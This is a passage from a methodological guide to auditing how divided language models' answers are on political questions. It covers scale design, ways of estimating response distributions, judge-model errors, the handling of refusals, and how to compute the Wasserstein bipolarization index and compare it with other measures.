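A four-point scale is better than a two-point one, but it can't distinguish the balanced model from the mildly divided one. A five- or seven-point scale distinguishes all three models. But the mildly divided model's index is 0.50 on five points and 0.33 on seven, only because the mildest answers on a seven-point scale lie closer to neutral. So indexes are comparable only between models that answered on the same scale.

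Adding points to a scale does not always make it more precise. *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales* (2025), a study of survey scales, found that if measurement error grows with the number of options, the best number is 4, 5 or 7. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) found that language models tend to bunch their scores at the midpoint and at whole numbers, so a scale from 0 to 100 is probably less precise than it looks. A five-point scale with a neutral midpoint should be enough for most audits.

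An auditor who uses stance scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 assumes that the step from "strongly favour" to "somewhat favour" is as large as the step from "somewhat favour" to neutral. Jo and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this. If half the answers score *a* and the other half 1 − *a*, with *a* below 0.5, the p=1 index is 1 − 2*a*. An even split between "somewhat favour" and "somewhat oppose" therefore has an index of 0.5 with equal spacing, 0.7 if the auditor places those answers at 0.15 and 0.85, and 0.3 if they are at 0.35 and 0.65. A sensible check is to recompute the index with both alternative spacings and see whether the models keep their order.

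Some sets of options have no natural order. Merzlyakova and colleagues mention a survey question about when a woman who wants to be a top executive should have children. A widely used dataset numbers the options "early", "once established" and "not at all" as 1, 2 and 3, so an index computed from those numbers would be meaningless.

The ends of a scale can represent one-sided answers rather than radical ones. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, scored texts about political issues from "only pro" to "only con", much as Chalkidis did. In their example, "Capitalism is great!" is at one end, "Capitalism is terrible!" is at the other, and "Capitalism is good but has risks" is one step from the first. On this scale, a text that praises a modest tax credit and mentions no drawbacks is at the "only pro" end.

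Badly chosen poles can even produce division. Merzlyakova and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B short stories that left open, for example, whether a boy or a girl was bad at maths. They asked how strongly the model agreed that it was the boy and, separately, that it was the girl. Gemma's overall bias score was −0.1% on a scale from −100% to +100%. Yet 24.4% of its answers leaned strongly toward the stereotype, and equally extreme answers in the other direction offset them almost entirely.

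The extreme scores behind this mean could come from caution, because the scoring counts rejecting the claim about the boy as pointing to the girl, and vice versa. A cautious model that strongly disagreed with both statements would get one score at each extreme. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell such caution from bias. Naming opposite positions at the two ends of the scale, such as "taxes should rise a lot" and "taxes should fall a lot", avoids the problem, because a model that rejects both can choose the middle.

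### Three ways to get the distribution

The most direct way to estimate a response distribution is to send the same prompt many times, each time in a new conversation, and count the answers. In *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024), the estimated share of option *c* is

$$\hat{P}(c)=\frac{1}{M^*}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[r_m=c]$$

where *r* is one of *M* answers, the term in the sum is 1 if that answer is *c* and 0 if not, and *M*\* is the number of valid answers. This method works with any model and with free text, and it measures what users would get at the same settings. Its drawbacks are the cost and the chance variation in small samples.

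Asking for many answers in one reply takes fewer requests than asking for each answer separately, but the two methods aren't equivalent. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a version in which the model writes a string of 30 digits, one per sampled answer. Each digit depends on the ones before it, so a model could write a varied string even if it would give the same answer to 30 separate requests.

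**Option probabilities.** Some providers reveal the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token. If the answer is a single letter, one request can then give the share for each option that repeated draws at temperature 1 would approach. The auditor adds up the probabilities of tokens that mean the same thing, then divides each sum by the total for all valid options. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) adds up the probabilities of "Yes" and "YES", for example.

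A scale from 0 to 100 takes more work, because some models write 23 as a 2 followed by a 3. The solution in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) is to multiply:

$$P(23)=P(\text{first}=2)\times P(\text{second}=3\mid\text{first}=2)$$

A lone 2 counts as an answer only if the text ends there. Otherwise it would take in the probability of 20 to 29.

Many providers show only the most likely tokens, so some answer options may be missing. The procedure in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) divides the leftover probability equally among the missing options, but caps each share at the probability of the least likely visible option. If no valid option is visible, it treats all options as equally likely. That last step would be a serious mistake in an audit of division, because five equal shares give a p=1 index of 0.6, and a question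 about which the auditor had learned nothing would look fairly divided. The rule in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* is safer because it excludes any case where the visible valid answers have a total probability below 0.90.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, cause a different problem. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) read the probabilities of such models at the first token after the reasoning. By then, the model may have settled on an answer. If it reaches a left-wing answer in half of its attempts and a right-wing answer in the other half, the probabilities in each attempt could show near certainty, and only repeated attempts would reveal the split.

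Option probabilities can also depend on how the options are presented. Ahnert and colleagues had ten open-weight models play survey respondents in the United States and Germany, and presented the options in four ways, with or without letters and in the original or reversed order. For the largest models, agreement between answers across the four versions (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.27 when they took the most likely first token as the answer, and 0.74 when the models had to write out one of the valid options.

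**Stated distributions.** An auditor can also ask the model to write down a percentage for each option, but this doesn't measure the same thing as the model's token probabilities. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked three open-weight models to predict how people in 66 countries and regions answered the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. The stated distributions were slightly flatter than real public opinion, with an average entropy of 0.83 to 0.87 compared with 0.77. The token probabilities were much too concentrated, with an average entropy of 0.17 to 0.51.

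Liu and colleagues interpret the stated percentages as what the model knows about a group and the option probabilities as how it behaves. The distinction also applies outside politics. When *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the two approaches for travel destinations, asking repeatedly for a single destination produced almost no variety, while asking for a distribution produced 34 or 35 destinations.

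Stated percentages are good for forecasting opinion, as Gong and colleagues found, but poor evidence of whether the model's own answers are divided. Repeated draws should be the main evidence of division, with option probabilities as a check where available.

### Multiple choice or free text

Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare and can be scored without a judge, but few people ask a chatbot to choose from a list of political options. For this reason, *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological mimicry, collected answers both on a five-point scale and as free text.

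The two formats often give different results. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) compared them using 2,000 social media posts by politicians from ten countries. For each post, Gemma 3 12B answered five multiple-choice questions about its stance, with the options support, oppose, neutral and not sure. It also wrote a direct reply to the politician and a comment to go with a quotation of the post. A judge model sorted these two free-text answers into the same four categories.

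The researchers kept the 1,460 posts on which at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. Even among these, the multiple-choice stance matched the direct reply in only 59.8% of cases (873) and the quoted reply in 55.4% (809). All three matched in 48.9%. (The paper also gives a figure of 75.8% for multiple choice and quoted replies, which contradicts the 55.4%. It probably refers to the two free-text formats.)

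Random variation should explain little of the mismatch, because the model ran at temperature 0. The judge's errors explain some of it. In a check of 35 answers of each type, the judge labeled 31 direct replies and 28 quoted replies correctly. If those rates hold generally, its errors could account for at most 11 of the 40 percentage points of mismatch for direct replies, and 20 of the 45 for quoted ones. Osman and colleagues also read 30 of the disagreements closely. They found that the judge had given three wrong labels, and that 22 answers took a side only weakly or with qualifications. Many of the mismatches may be between a mild stance and a neutral one rather than between support and opposition.

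That result comes from one fairly small model reacting to short, informal posts, and other studies have found better agreement. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) tested seven models for geopolitical bias by asking them to explain their reasoning in a sentence or two and then choose A or B. For six of them, the overall direction of the bias was the same as when they had to choose immediately. This is an easier test, because the free text still ended in a forced choice and the study compared each model's overall lean, not its individual answers.

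Researchers also disagree about which format shows more bias. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which forced choices became close to random after correction for option order and labels, and another that found stronger cultural effects when the model could answer freely. Merzlyakova and colleagues found that changing the format could reverse a ranking of models. When a story didn't give enough information to answer the question, Mistral 7B had the most gender bias of their three models in multiple choice (16.4%) and the least in free text (1.4%), mainly because it more often responded that the answer was unclear.

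Collecting free text does not help if the auditor then scores it on a scale with no middle. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) let models answer in their own words, then matched each answer to an option on the Political Compass, a popular online test. Those options run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with no neutral point, so even a balanced answer is scored as agreement or disagreement.

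Free-text answers are better evidence for claims about what users see. Also asking the same questions as multiple choice shows whether how divided the answers are depends on the format.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge's errors can cancel out in the mean and still distort the index. Suppose half of a model's answers are at each pole, and the judge wrongly scores a fifth of the answers at each pole as neutral. The mean remains 0.5, but the p=1 index falls from 1 to 0.8 because the errors have moved answers out of two real clusters. Now suppose the model always gives a balanced answer, and the judge wrongly puts a tenth of the answers at each pole. The mean is again 0.5, but the index rises from 0 to 0.2, and a chart of the scores would show a small false cluster at each pole.

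Lim and Röttger checked for such errors more thoroughly than most. They had two annotators per language score 500 answers by hand, half in English and half in Chinese, and tested six candidate judges against those scores. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a macro F1 score of 0.813. F1 combines the share of a judge's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and macro F1 averages this over the five stances and refusal.

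For measuring division, an auditor also needs to know which categories the judge confuses. Mistaking "only pro" for "mostly pro" moves an answer by 0.25, while mistaking it for "only con" moves it by 1. The hand-scored sample can provide this information. If *C* is the rate at which the judge gives label *k* to answers that belong in category *j*, and *t* is the true share of each category, the shares the auditor should expect to see are

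$$s_k=\sum_j t_j\,C_{jk}$$

The auditor knows *s* and has estimated *C*, so they can usually solve for *t* and compute the index from the corrected shares. This requires many hand-scored answers in every category, far more than 35 in total.

The scale given to the judge also affects its scores. Jo and colleagues had five models rate the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from American news articles on 16 different scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as the number of points or the use of negative numbers, moved 13% to 15% of the sentences between left, centre and right. Depending on the scale, the models placed 44% to 67% of the sentences in the centre, compared with 19% in the human labels.

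That comparison is a little unfair, because the human labels described the news outlet, not the sentence. But a judge that overuses the middle of the scale would make a divided model look less divided than it is. Agreement with the human labels fell from 0.58 on three-point scales to 0.48 on 21-point scales, and adding a detailed rubric lowered it from 0.56 to 0.51.

If several judges score each answer, the auditor should not average their scores before computing the index. If one judge scores an answer 0 and another scores it 1, the average is 0.5, which represents a balanced answer that neither judge reported. A majority vote, which Chalkidis used, avoids this.

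When researchers publish the share of answers in every category, as Lim and Röttger did, readers can see differences that the mean doesn't show. For English prompts about China, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.55 and Qwen-3 averaged 0.54 on a stance scale from 0 ("only pro") to 1 ("only con"). But 21.9% of DeepSeek's answers were entirely one-sided, compared with 13.0% of Qwen's. These figures pool 30 issues, so they don't show whether DeepSeek was divided on any one of them.

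### Counting refusals

Suppose an auditor sends one prompt 200 times and gets 40 answers at each pole and 120 refusals. The mean is 0.5 whether the auditor drops the refusals or counts them as neutral, but the p=1 index is 1.0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. The table compares this model with two others.

| 200 draws | Refusals dropped | Refusals counted as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 40 at each pole, 120 refusals | 1.0 | 0.4 |
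| 40 at each pole, 120 balanced answers | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 at one pole, 100 refusals | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Counting refusals as neutral makes the first two models look identical, although one gives most users both sides and the other gives them no answer. It also makes the third model look divided, even though all its actual answers are on the same side. Dropping refusals avoids both errors, but an index of 1.0 then describes only the 40% of draws that produced an answer.

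In some studies, refusals are too rare to matter much. Lim and Röttger recorded rates between 0.2% and 5.3%, perhaps because they asked for help with writing and not for the model's opinion. Qwen-3 had the highest rate, on China-related issues in Chinese, but refused only 1.7% of the equivalent English prompts. Refusals can therefore be common on the most sensitive questions even when the overall rate is low.

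Judges also tend to mix refusals with other answers. Jo and colleagues told their models to assign the midpoint to texts that were balanced, were ambiguous or showed no evidence of a leaning. In the free-text survey answers that Merzlyakova and colleagues collected, the "refused" category included neutral replies such as "neither" whenever the original question had no such option.

The judge should therefore use separate labels for refusals, evasive answers that take no position, and balanced answers that set out both sides. Only the balanced answers belong at 0.5. For each question, the auditor can then report the rate of each label, an index computed without the refusals and evasions, and the number of answers used to compute it. For the first row of the table, the auditor would report a refusal rate of 60%, no balanced answers, and an index of 1.0 from 80 answers.

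## Computing the Wasserstein bipolarization index

The bipolarization index measures how close a model's response distribution is to having half the answers at each pole. An auditor first sets aside refusals and gives every other answer a stance score from 0 to 1, then computes the index from those scores with a few lines of arithmetic.

*The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (Lee and Sobel, 2024) presents a measure of how polarized the public is on a survey question. The final version appeared in the June 2026 issue of *The Annals of Applied Statistics*. No published audit seems to have applied the index to a model's repeated answers, but the calculation is the same if those answers take the place of respondents' answers.

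### Moving answers to the poles

The Wasserstein distance is the least movement that turns one distribution into another. The usual comparison is with piles of earth, where the cost of reshaping one pile into another depends on how much earth has to move and how far. If $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of answers that moves from point $x_i$ to point $y_j$, the distance of order *p* is

$$W_p=\Big(\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-y_j|^p\,\pi_{ij}\Big)^{1/p}$$

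where the minimum is over all plans that turn the first distribution into the second. At p=1, moving an answer costs as much as the distance it travels. At p=2 it costs the square of the distance, so one long move is more expensive than two moves of half the length.

Researchers already use this distance to compare models with people. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a model's answers to 100 queries against those of human survey respondents, on a scale from 1 to 10. At p=1 the distance has a simple formula,

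$$W_1=\sum_{k=1}^{9}|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)|$$

where $F_P(k)$ and $F_Q(k)$ are the shares of human and model answers at or below point *k*. Lee and Sobel's index uses the same kind of distance, but it replaces the human answers with a fixed reference, half the answers at each pole.

The index needs a distance that accounts for how far apart the points are. Total variation distance ignores this, because it is the largest difference between the shares that two distributions assign to any set of points. A model that always answers 0.5 and a model that splits evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 both have the maximum total variation distance from the reference, 1, because neither ever answers at a pole. The Wasserstein distance at p=1 is 0.5 for the neutral model and 0.25 for the split one.

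The optimal plan is easy to find when the destinations are two poles. Suppose a model gives two answers, 0.3 and 0.6, and one has to go to each pole. Moving 0.3 down to 0 and 0.6 up to 1 takes 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 of movement. Moving them the other way takes 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. The difference is twice the gap between the two answers, because each answer now has to cross that gap. Lee and Sobel prove that crossing is never better at any order *p*, so in the optimal plan the lower half of the answers moves to 0 and the upper half moves to 1.

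The "lower half" means the lowest-ranked half of the answers, not those below the midpoint of the scale. If a model answers 0.1 in half its draws and 0.3 in the other half, the answers at 0.3 must move to 1, although 0 is closer. If eight out of ten answers are at 0, five stay there and three move from 0 to 1.

### The five axioms

Before turning to this distance, Lee and Sobel wrote down five properties, or axioms, that a measure of polarization should have. They adapted several from economists' work on the shrinking middle class.

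Two of the axioms make scores comparable. The first requires identical response distributions to get identical scores, whoever or whatever produced them. The second requires that shifting the scale leave the distance unchanged and that stretching the scale increase the distance in proportion. An auditor can therefore code the same five options as 1 to 5 or as 0 to 1 and get the same index after rescaling.

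Another axiom requires the measure to be a distance in the mathematical sense. It must be zero only when the two distributions are identical, it must be the same in both directions, and the distance between two distributions must never exceed the sum of their distances to a third.

The last two axioms describe what polarization is. Under the spread axiom, moving answers away from the centre toward the pole on their own side must never make the distribution less polarized. The centre is usually the median, the point with half the answers on either side, and the axiom doesn't cover moves that send more than half the answers to one side. This limit matters when a model that always answers neutrally starts to give some of its answers at pole 0. Its p=1 index rises to 0.5 as half its answers move to the pole. If the other half follow, the index falls back to 0, because the model is unanimous again.

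The clustering axiom says that moving answers on the same side of the centre closer together, without changing their mean, must never make the distribution less polarized. The idea is that two tight camps are more polarized than two loose ones. Suppose two answers in the lower half are at 0 and 0.5, and both move to 0.25. At p=1, the index depends on their distances to pole 0, which still add up to 0.5, so it doesn't change. At p=2, it depends on the squared distances, whose sum falls from 0.25 to 0.125, so the index rises.

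Both axioms allow a score to stay the same, and the *p* = 1 version satisfies the clustering axiom only for that reason, as Lee and Sobel show in their proof. An auditor who wants a measure that responds to clustering needs a *p* above 1.

### From a list of answers to an index

To compute the index, sort the *n* stance scores from lowest to highest and write $x_{(i)}$ for the score in position *i*. If *n* is even, the distance to the reference is

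$$W_p^p=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i\le n/2}x_{(i)}^p+\sum_{i>n/2}\big(1-x_{(i)}\big)^p\right)$$

If *n* is odd, half of the middle answer goes to each pole. The index is then

$$I_p=1-2^{1/p}\,W_p$$

The factor in front of the distance puts the index on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is greatest when every answer is at one pole, because half of them would have to move the full length of the scale. $W_p^p$ is then 1/2, and the index is 0. When half the answers are at each pole, none have to move, so the index is 1.

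Lee (2026) released a package for the calculation in R, a programming language for statistics. Its name is WBI, although the 2024 draft of the paper uses an earlier name, WPI. Lee's manual, *Wasserstein Bipolarization Index*, illustrates it with twenty answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and these are few enough to work through by hand:

| | Answers in order | Destination | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances |
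|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ten | 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 20, 20, 25, 30, 30 | 0 | 145 | 3,425 |
| Upper ten | 50, 50, 65, 80, 85, 90, 90, 95, 100, 100 | 100 | 195 | 7,075 |

The average distance is 340/20 = 17, or 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The p=1 index is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.17 = 0.66. The average squared distance is 10,500/20 = 525, or 0.0525 after rescaling, and its square root is 0.229. The p=2 index is therefore 1 − √2 × 0.229 ≈ 0.68.

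The package also provides confidence intervals, which an auditor needs because a different set of draws would give a slightly different index. Its reference distribution always puts half the answers at each pole, so it can't compute the version of the index that splits answers at the neutral point.

### Two shortcuts

The following two formulas for the index follow from Lee and Sobel's definition, although they don't give them. The formulas make it much easier to see what raises the index.

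Let *U* be the sum of the scores in the upper half divided by *n*, and *L* the sum of the scores in the lower half divided by *n*. At p=1, the lower half contributes *L* to the distance and the upper half contributes 1/2 − *U*, so

$$W_1=\tfrac{1}{2}-(U-L)$$

Now let *d* be the mean absolute deviation from the median, which is the average distance between an answer and the median answer. Half the answers lie above the median and half below, so the median itself cancels out of the sum and *d* is simply *U* − *L*. Putting this into the definition of the index gives

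$$I_1=1-2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-d\right)=2d$$

The p=1 index is therefore twice the average distance from the median. In Lee's example, the median is 40 and the average distance from it is 33, or 0.33 after dividing by 100, so the index is again 0.66.

Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, derive the same quantity by starting from consensus instead of a split between the poles. They define polarization as the least effort needed to bring everyone to a single opinion. At p=1, the opinion that takes the least effort to reach is the median. In their example, 20 people are at 0, 30 at 0.8 and 50 at 1. Bringing everyone to 0.8 takes 20 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 26 units of effort, or 0.26 per person, so the p=1 index would be twice that, 0.52. They prove that when the total mass is 1, this effort equals one half minus the distance to the reference,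 so at p=1 opinions take more effort to unite the closer they are to a split between the poles.

The formula also has an older relative. Ruedin, in *Calculate ordinal dispersion*, documents a measure that Robert Leik published in 1966, and the code in *R/Leik.R* computes it from the cumulative shares. On a scale with *m* equally spaced points, Leik's measure works out to be the p=1 index:

$$I_1=\frac{2}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\min\big(F_k,\,1-F_k\big)$$

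where $F_k$ is the share of answers at or below point *k*. This is the easiest form to use with a table of percentages.

The p=2 version takes one more step. For the upper half, the squared distance $(1-x)^2$ expands to $x^2+1-2x$, so

$$W_2^2=\overline{x^2}+\tfrac{1}{2}-2U$$

where the bar denotes the average over all answers. If μ is the mean and *V* the variance, the average of $x^2$ is $V+\mu^2$. Also, *U* + *L* = μ and *U* − *L* = *d*, so 2*U* = μ + *d*. Substituting and rearranging gives

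$$W_2^2=V+\left(\mu-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2+\tfrac{1}{4}-d$$

In Lee's example, the variance is 0.1319, the mean is 0.475 and *d* is 0.33, and the formula returns 0.0525 as before.

The variance term increases the distance, and a greater distance means a lower index. So if two models have the same mean and the same *d*, the one whose answers vary less gets the higher p=2 index. Clustering the answers more tightly on each side therefore raises the index, because it lowers the variance without changing *d*. The second term lowers the index for any model whose mean is away from neutral. The p=1 formula has neither term and measures only spread.

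### Vaccine mandates in eleven countries

Lee and Sobel applied both versions to a survey from November 2020 to January 2021. People in 11 countries rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that their government should make the COVID-19 vaccine mandatory for everybody. The United States and the United Kingdom were the most polarized, and China, India and France were the least.

The survey team had sorted eight of the countries into three groups by looking at charts of the answers. The index roughly reproduced the order of the groups but not the clear boundaries between them. With p=1, Australia was significantly less polarized than the United States and the United Kingdom, but the other two countries in the middle group, Brazil and Colombia, were not.

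The choice of *p* changed how a few countries ranked. France was more polarized than China at p=1 and less polarized at p=2. Brazil and Australia also swapped places, but their confidence intervals overlapped at both values of *p*, so that reversal may be due to chance.

Lee and Sobel explain the reversal between France and China partly by clustering. Chinese answers gathered on both sides of the median, while French answers gathered mainly near 0. Their other explanation is location: at p=2, a cluster of answers near 0.75 counts as more polarized than the same cluster near 0. The size of this effect is easiest to see when all the answers are at a single point *x*. The p=2 index is then

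$$I_2=1-\sqrt{x^2+(1-x)^2}$$

which is 0 at either pole, 0.21 at 0.25 and 0.29 at 0.5. The p=1 index is 0 in every case.

Lee and Sobel consider this an advantage of their index. Research on public opinion suggests that extreme views are harder to change than moderate ones, so a public that agrees on an extreme position is further from splitting into two camps than one that agrees on a moderate position. It is hard to see how this argument applies to a language model, because each answer is sampled independently and an audit of division measures how much the answers differ now, not how easily they might come to differ later.

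### Six response distributions

The next table gives both versions of the index for six constructed models, each answering one prompt on a five-point scale. The columns labeled 0 to 1 show the percentage of answers at each point.

| Model | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | $I_1$ | $I_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Half at each pole | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
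| Half neutral, a quarter at each pole | 25 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half at each moderate position | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Random | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Lopsided extremist | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

All but the lopsided extremist have a mean bias score of 0.5. The index separates most of them, but some of its rankings are surprising.

The random model scores 0.6 at p=1, more than the model that gives extreme answers in half its draws. Nothing is wrong with the calculation, because answers picked at random from five points really are far apart on average. But a high index doesn't show that a model has two opposing positions. It may have no position at all. The score for random answers also depends on the number of options:

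| Equally likely options | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 101 (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $I_1$ for random answers | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Leik knew about this pattern in his own measure and, according to Ruedin, defended it because answers are more likely to be polarized by chance when there are fewer categories. Auditors can address this by printing the random score next to the model's. If a model scores 0.6 on a five-point scale, only the percentages at each point can show whether its answers are spread evenly or gathered in two groups.

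The models in the third and fourth rows have the same p=1 index, but the p=2 index is higher for the one that splits between moderate positions. This follows from the clustering axiom, since that model's answers form two tight groups and the other's fall in three places. Whether this ranking is right depends on the purpose. For a political scientist looking for opposing camps, a public that splits cleanly into mild supporters and mild opponents may well be more polarized than one in which half the people are neutral. For a chatbot, the model with three groups is probably more worrying, because it gives a quarter of its users an extreme answer on one side and another quarter an extreme answer on the other, while the model with two groups never gives an extreme answer.

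Using p=2 also has some merit here because it scores the moderate split higher than random answers, while p=1 scores it lower. Comparing the two versions therefore gives a hint of whether the answers form groups.

The bottom row shows the most serious problem with p=2. The lopsided extremist gives only extreme answers and contradicts itself in a fifth of them, yet its p=2 index is lower than that of the model that is always neutral. To see why, let *s* be the share of answers at the less common pole. A share of 1/2 − *s* then has to cross the entire scale, which gives

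$$I_2=1-\sqrt{1-2s}$$

At p=2, a model with *s* = 0.25 gets the same score as the neutral model, 0.29. Any model that splits its answers between the poles more unevenly than three to one therefore scores as less divided than a model that never takes a side. An auditor who ranked models by this index and treated a low score as good would rank some models that give only extreme answers above the neutral one.

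The p=1 index doesn't have this fault. It is 0 whenever a model always gives the same answer, wherever that answer is on the scale, and it rises steadily as a split between the poles becomes more even. It is also easier to explain, as twice the average distance from the median. p=1 is therefore the better choice for the main result, with p=2 as an extra check on clustering for models whose average answers are close to neutral.

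### Splitting at the neutral point

A model that always answers at pole 0 has an index of 0 in both versions. That is correct for a measure of division, but it means that the index can't detect a model that always gives the same extreme answer, whereas a second form of the index can.

Lee and Sobel let the researcher choose the centre, and they mention a neutral point on the scale as one option. With the centre at 0.5, every answer moves to the pole on its own side, however many answers end up there. Neutral answers are equally far from both poles, so it makes no difference to the distance where they go. The distance becomes

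$$W_p^p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(x_i,\,1-x_i)^p$$

No answer has to travel further than 0.5, so a natural way to put the result on a scale from 0 to 1 is

$$M_p=1-2W_p$$

This midpoint-centred version is 0 if every answer is neutral and 1 if every answer is at a pole, even if they are all at the same one. It therefore measures how extreme the answers are, not how divided. At p=1 it reduces to twice the average distance from neutral:

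$$M_1=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x_i-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The rescaling differs from Lee and Sobel's general formula, which divides the distance by $\max(q^{1/p},(1-q)^{1/p})$, where *q* is the share of answers that moves to pole 0. When the split is at the neutral point, that formula can give different index values for the same answers. If every answer is neutral, for example, the p=1 index is 0 when the researcher sends half of them to each pole and 0.5 when the researcher sends them all to the same pole. Using 1 − 2*W* avoids this and rescales every model in the same way.

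*A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (Ginzburg, 2025) independently proposes a measure that gives the same values as $M_1$ when the centre is 0.5. Ginzburg treats polarization as the disappearance of the centre, so a distribution becomes more polarized if fewer people fall within every interval around a chosen central point. He argues that this point should depend on the question, and that for survey data it may be the neutral response.

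His analysis of American voters shows how much the choice can matter. Between 2008 and 2012, the variance of their positions on a left-right scale from 0 to 10 fell by only 0.52%, but polarization increased around every point to the right of 5, decreased around every point to the left of 5, and stayed the same around 5.

The next table compares the median-centred and midpoint-centred versions at p=1, using four of the models above and two new ones. The last column shows how much of the lean in opposite directions cancels out in the mean.

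| Model | Mean | Median-centred $I_1$ | Midpoint-centred $M_1$ | Hidden by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Always at pole 0 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Half at each pole | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% at pole 0, 20% at pole 1 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Half at each moderate position | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half at pole 0, half neutral | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

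The median-centred version gives the same score to the neutral model and the consistently extreme model. The midpoint-centred version separates those two, but it gives the same score to the consistently extreme model and the model that splits evenly between the poles. An auditor who reports both versions can distinguish all three models.

The bottom two rows show why the mean is still necessary. Both versions of the index are 0.5 for both models, but one model takes opposite sides while the other takes one side or none. The median-centred version is the same for both because it measures distance from each model's own median, not from neutral. So an index of 0.5 doesn't prove that a model gives answers on both sides of an issue.

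The mean settles the question. If no answers fall on opposite sides of neutral, the average distance from neutral is the same as the distance of the average from neutral, so $M_1$ equals |2μ − 1|. If some do, they partly cancel each other out in the mean, and $M_1$ is larger. The last column of the table is the difference:

$$M_1-|2\mu-1|$$

This difference is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the model that is half neutral and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for the model with two moderate positions. It requires no extra data and is the most direct measure of what an average bias score leaves out.

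An auditor should therefore report at least the mean bias score, the median-centred index and the midpoint-centred index for each prompt. Publishing the percentage of answers at each point also lets readers compute any other version of the index. They may need to, because these three figures can't distinguish the model with two moderate positions from the one that is neutral half the time and at each pole a quarter of the time. At p=1, all three figures are 0.5 for both models.

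Pooling answers hides where the division lies, so the auditor should compute these figures for each exact prompt before averaging them. The averages leave out division between users, which needs a separate calculation. *Statistical Methods for Measuring Public Opinion Polarization and Congressional Social Ties* (2025), a Columbia dissertation that Sobel supervised, adds a Wasserstein-based measure of the gap between the parties' voters. An auditor can adapt the idea by asking one question as a left-wing user and as a right-wing user, then computing $W_1$ between the two response distributions. If a model always gives the most extreme answer on the user's side, the distance is 1, although the index is 0 for each user separately. If it chooses between the two extremes at random with equal probability, the index is close to 1 for each user and the distance between them is close to 0.

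## Comparing the index with other measures of division

Social scientists measured polarization for decades before Lee and Sobel proposed the bipolarization index, and an auditor could apply any of these earlier measures to a model's answers. The choice of measure can change how models rank. The lopsided extremist from the last section, which gives 80% of its answers at one pole and 20% at the other, is the second most divided of the six constructed models on some measures and the second least divided on others.

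### Variance

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. On a scale from 0 to 1 it can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when half the answers are at each pole, so multiplying by 4 gives a score from 0 to 1:

$$4V=\frac{4}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)^2$$

This is also twice the average squared difference between two answers picked at random. In an audit, the variance therefore shows how differently the model would treat two people who sent the same prompt, with large differences counting most.

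Lee and Sobel reject variance as a measure of division because it falls as the answers on each side become more tightly grouped, which breaks their clustering axiom. On a five-point scale, the rescaled variance is 0.5 for random answers and only 0.25 for an even split between the two moderate positions.

Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, raise a similar objection about whole societies. If everyone's opinions are random, the variance on each issue is high, but no two groups consistently disagree. They instead sort people into two clusters by their answers to many questions, then measure how far apart the clusters are, how spread out each one is, and how equal they are in size. This method would be hard to use in an audit, because separately drawn answers to different questions don't come from a single respondent. The auditor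 would have to ask all the questions in one conversation, where earlier answers could influence later ones.

Many researchers report the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which exaggerates small minorities. If a model gives 95% of its answers at one pole and 5% at the other, the standard deviation is 0.44 of its maximum, while the rescaled variance is 0.19 and the p=1 index is 0.10.

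### Looking for two peaks

Sarle's bimodality coefficient is supposed to show whether a distribution has two peaks. Its formula is

$$b=\frac{g^2+1}{k+\dfrac{3(n-1)^2}{(n-2)(n-3)}}$$

where *g* is the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, and *k* is the excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are compared with a normal distribution. Researchers compare the result with 5/9, or about 0.555, the value for a continuous uniform distribution, and take anything higher as a sign of two peaks.

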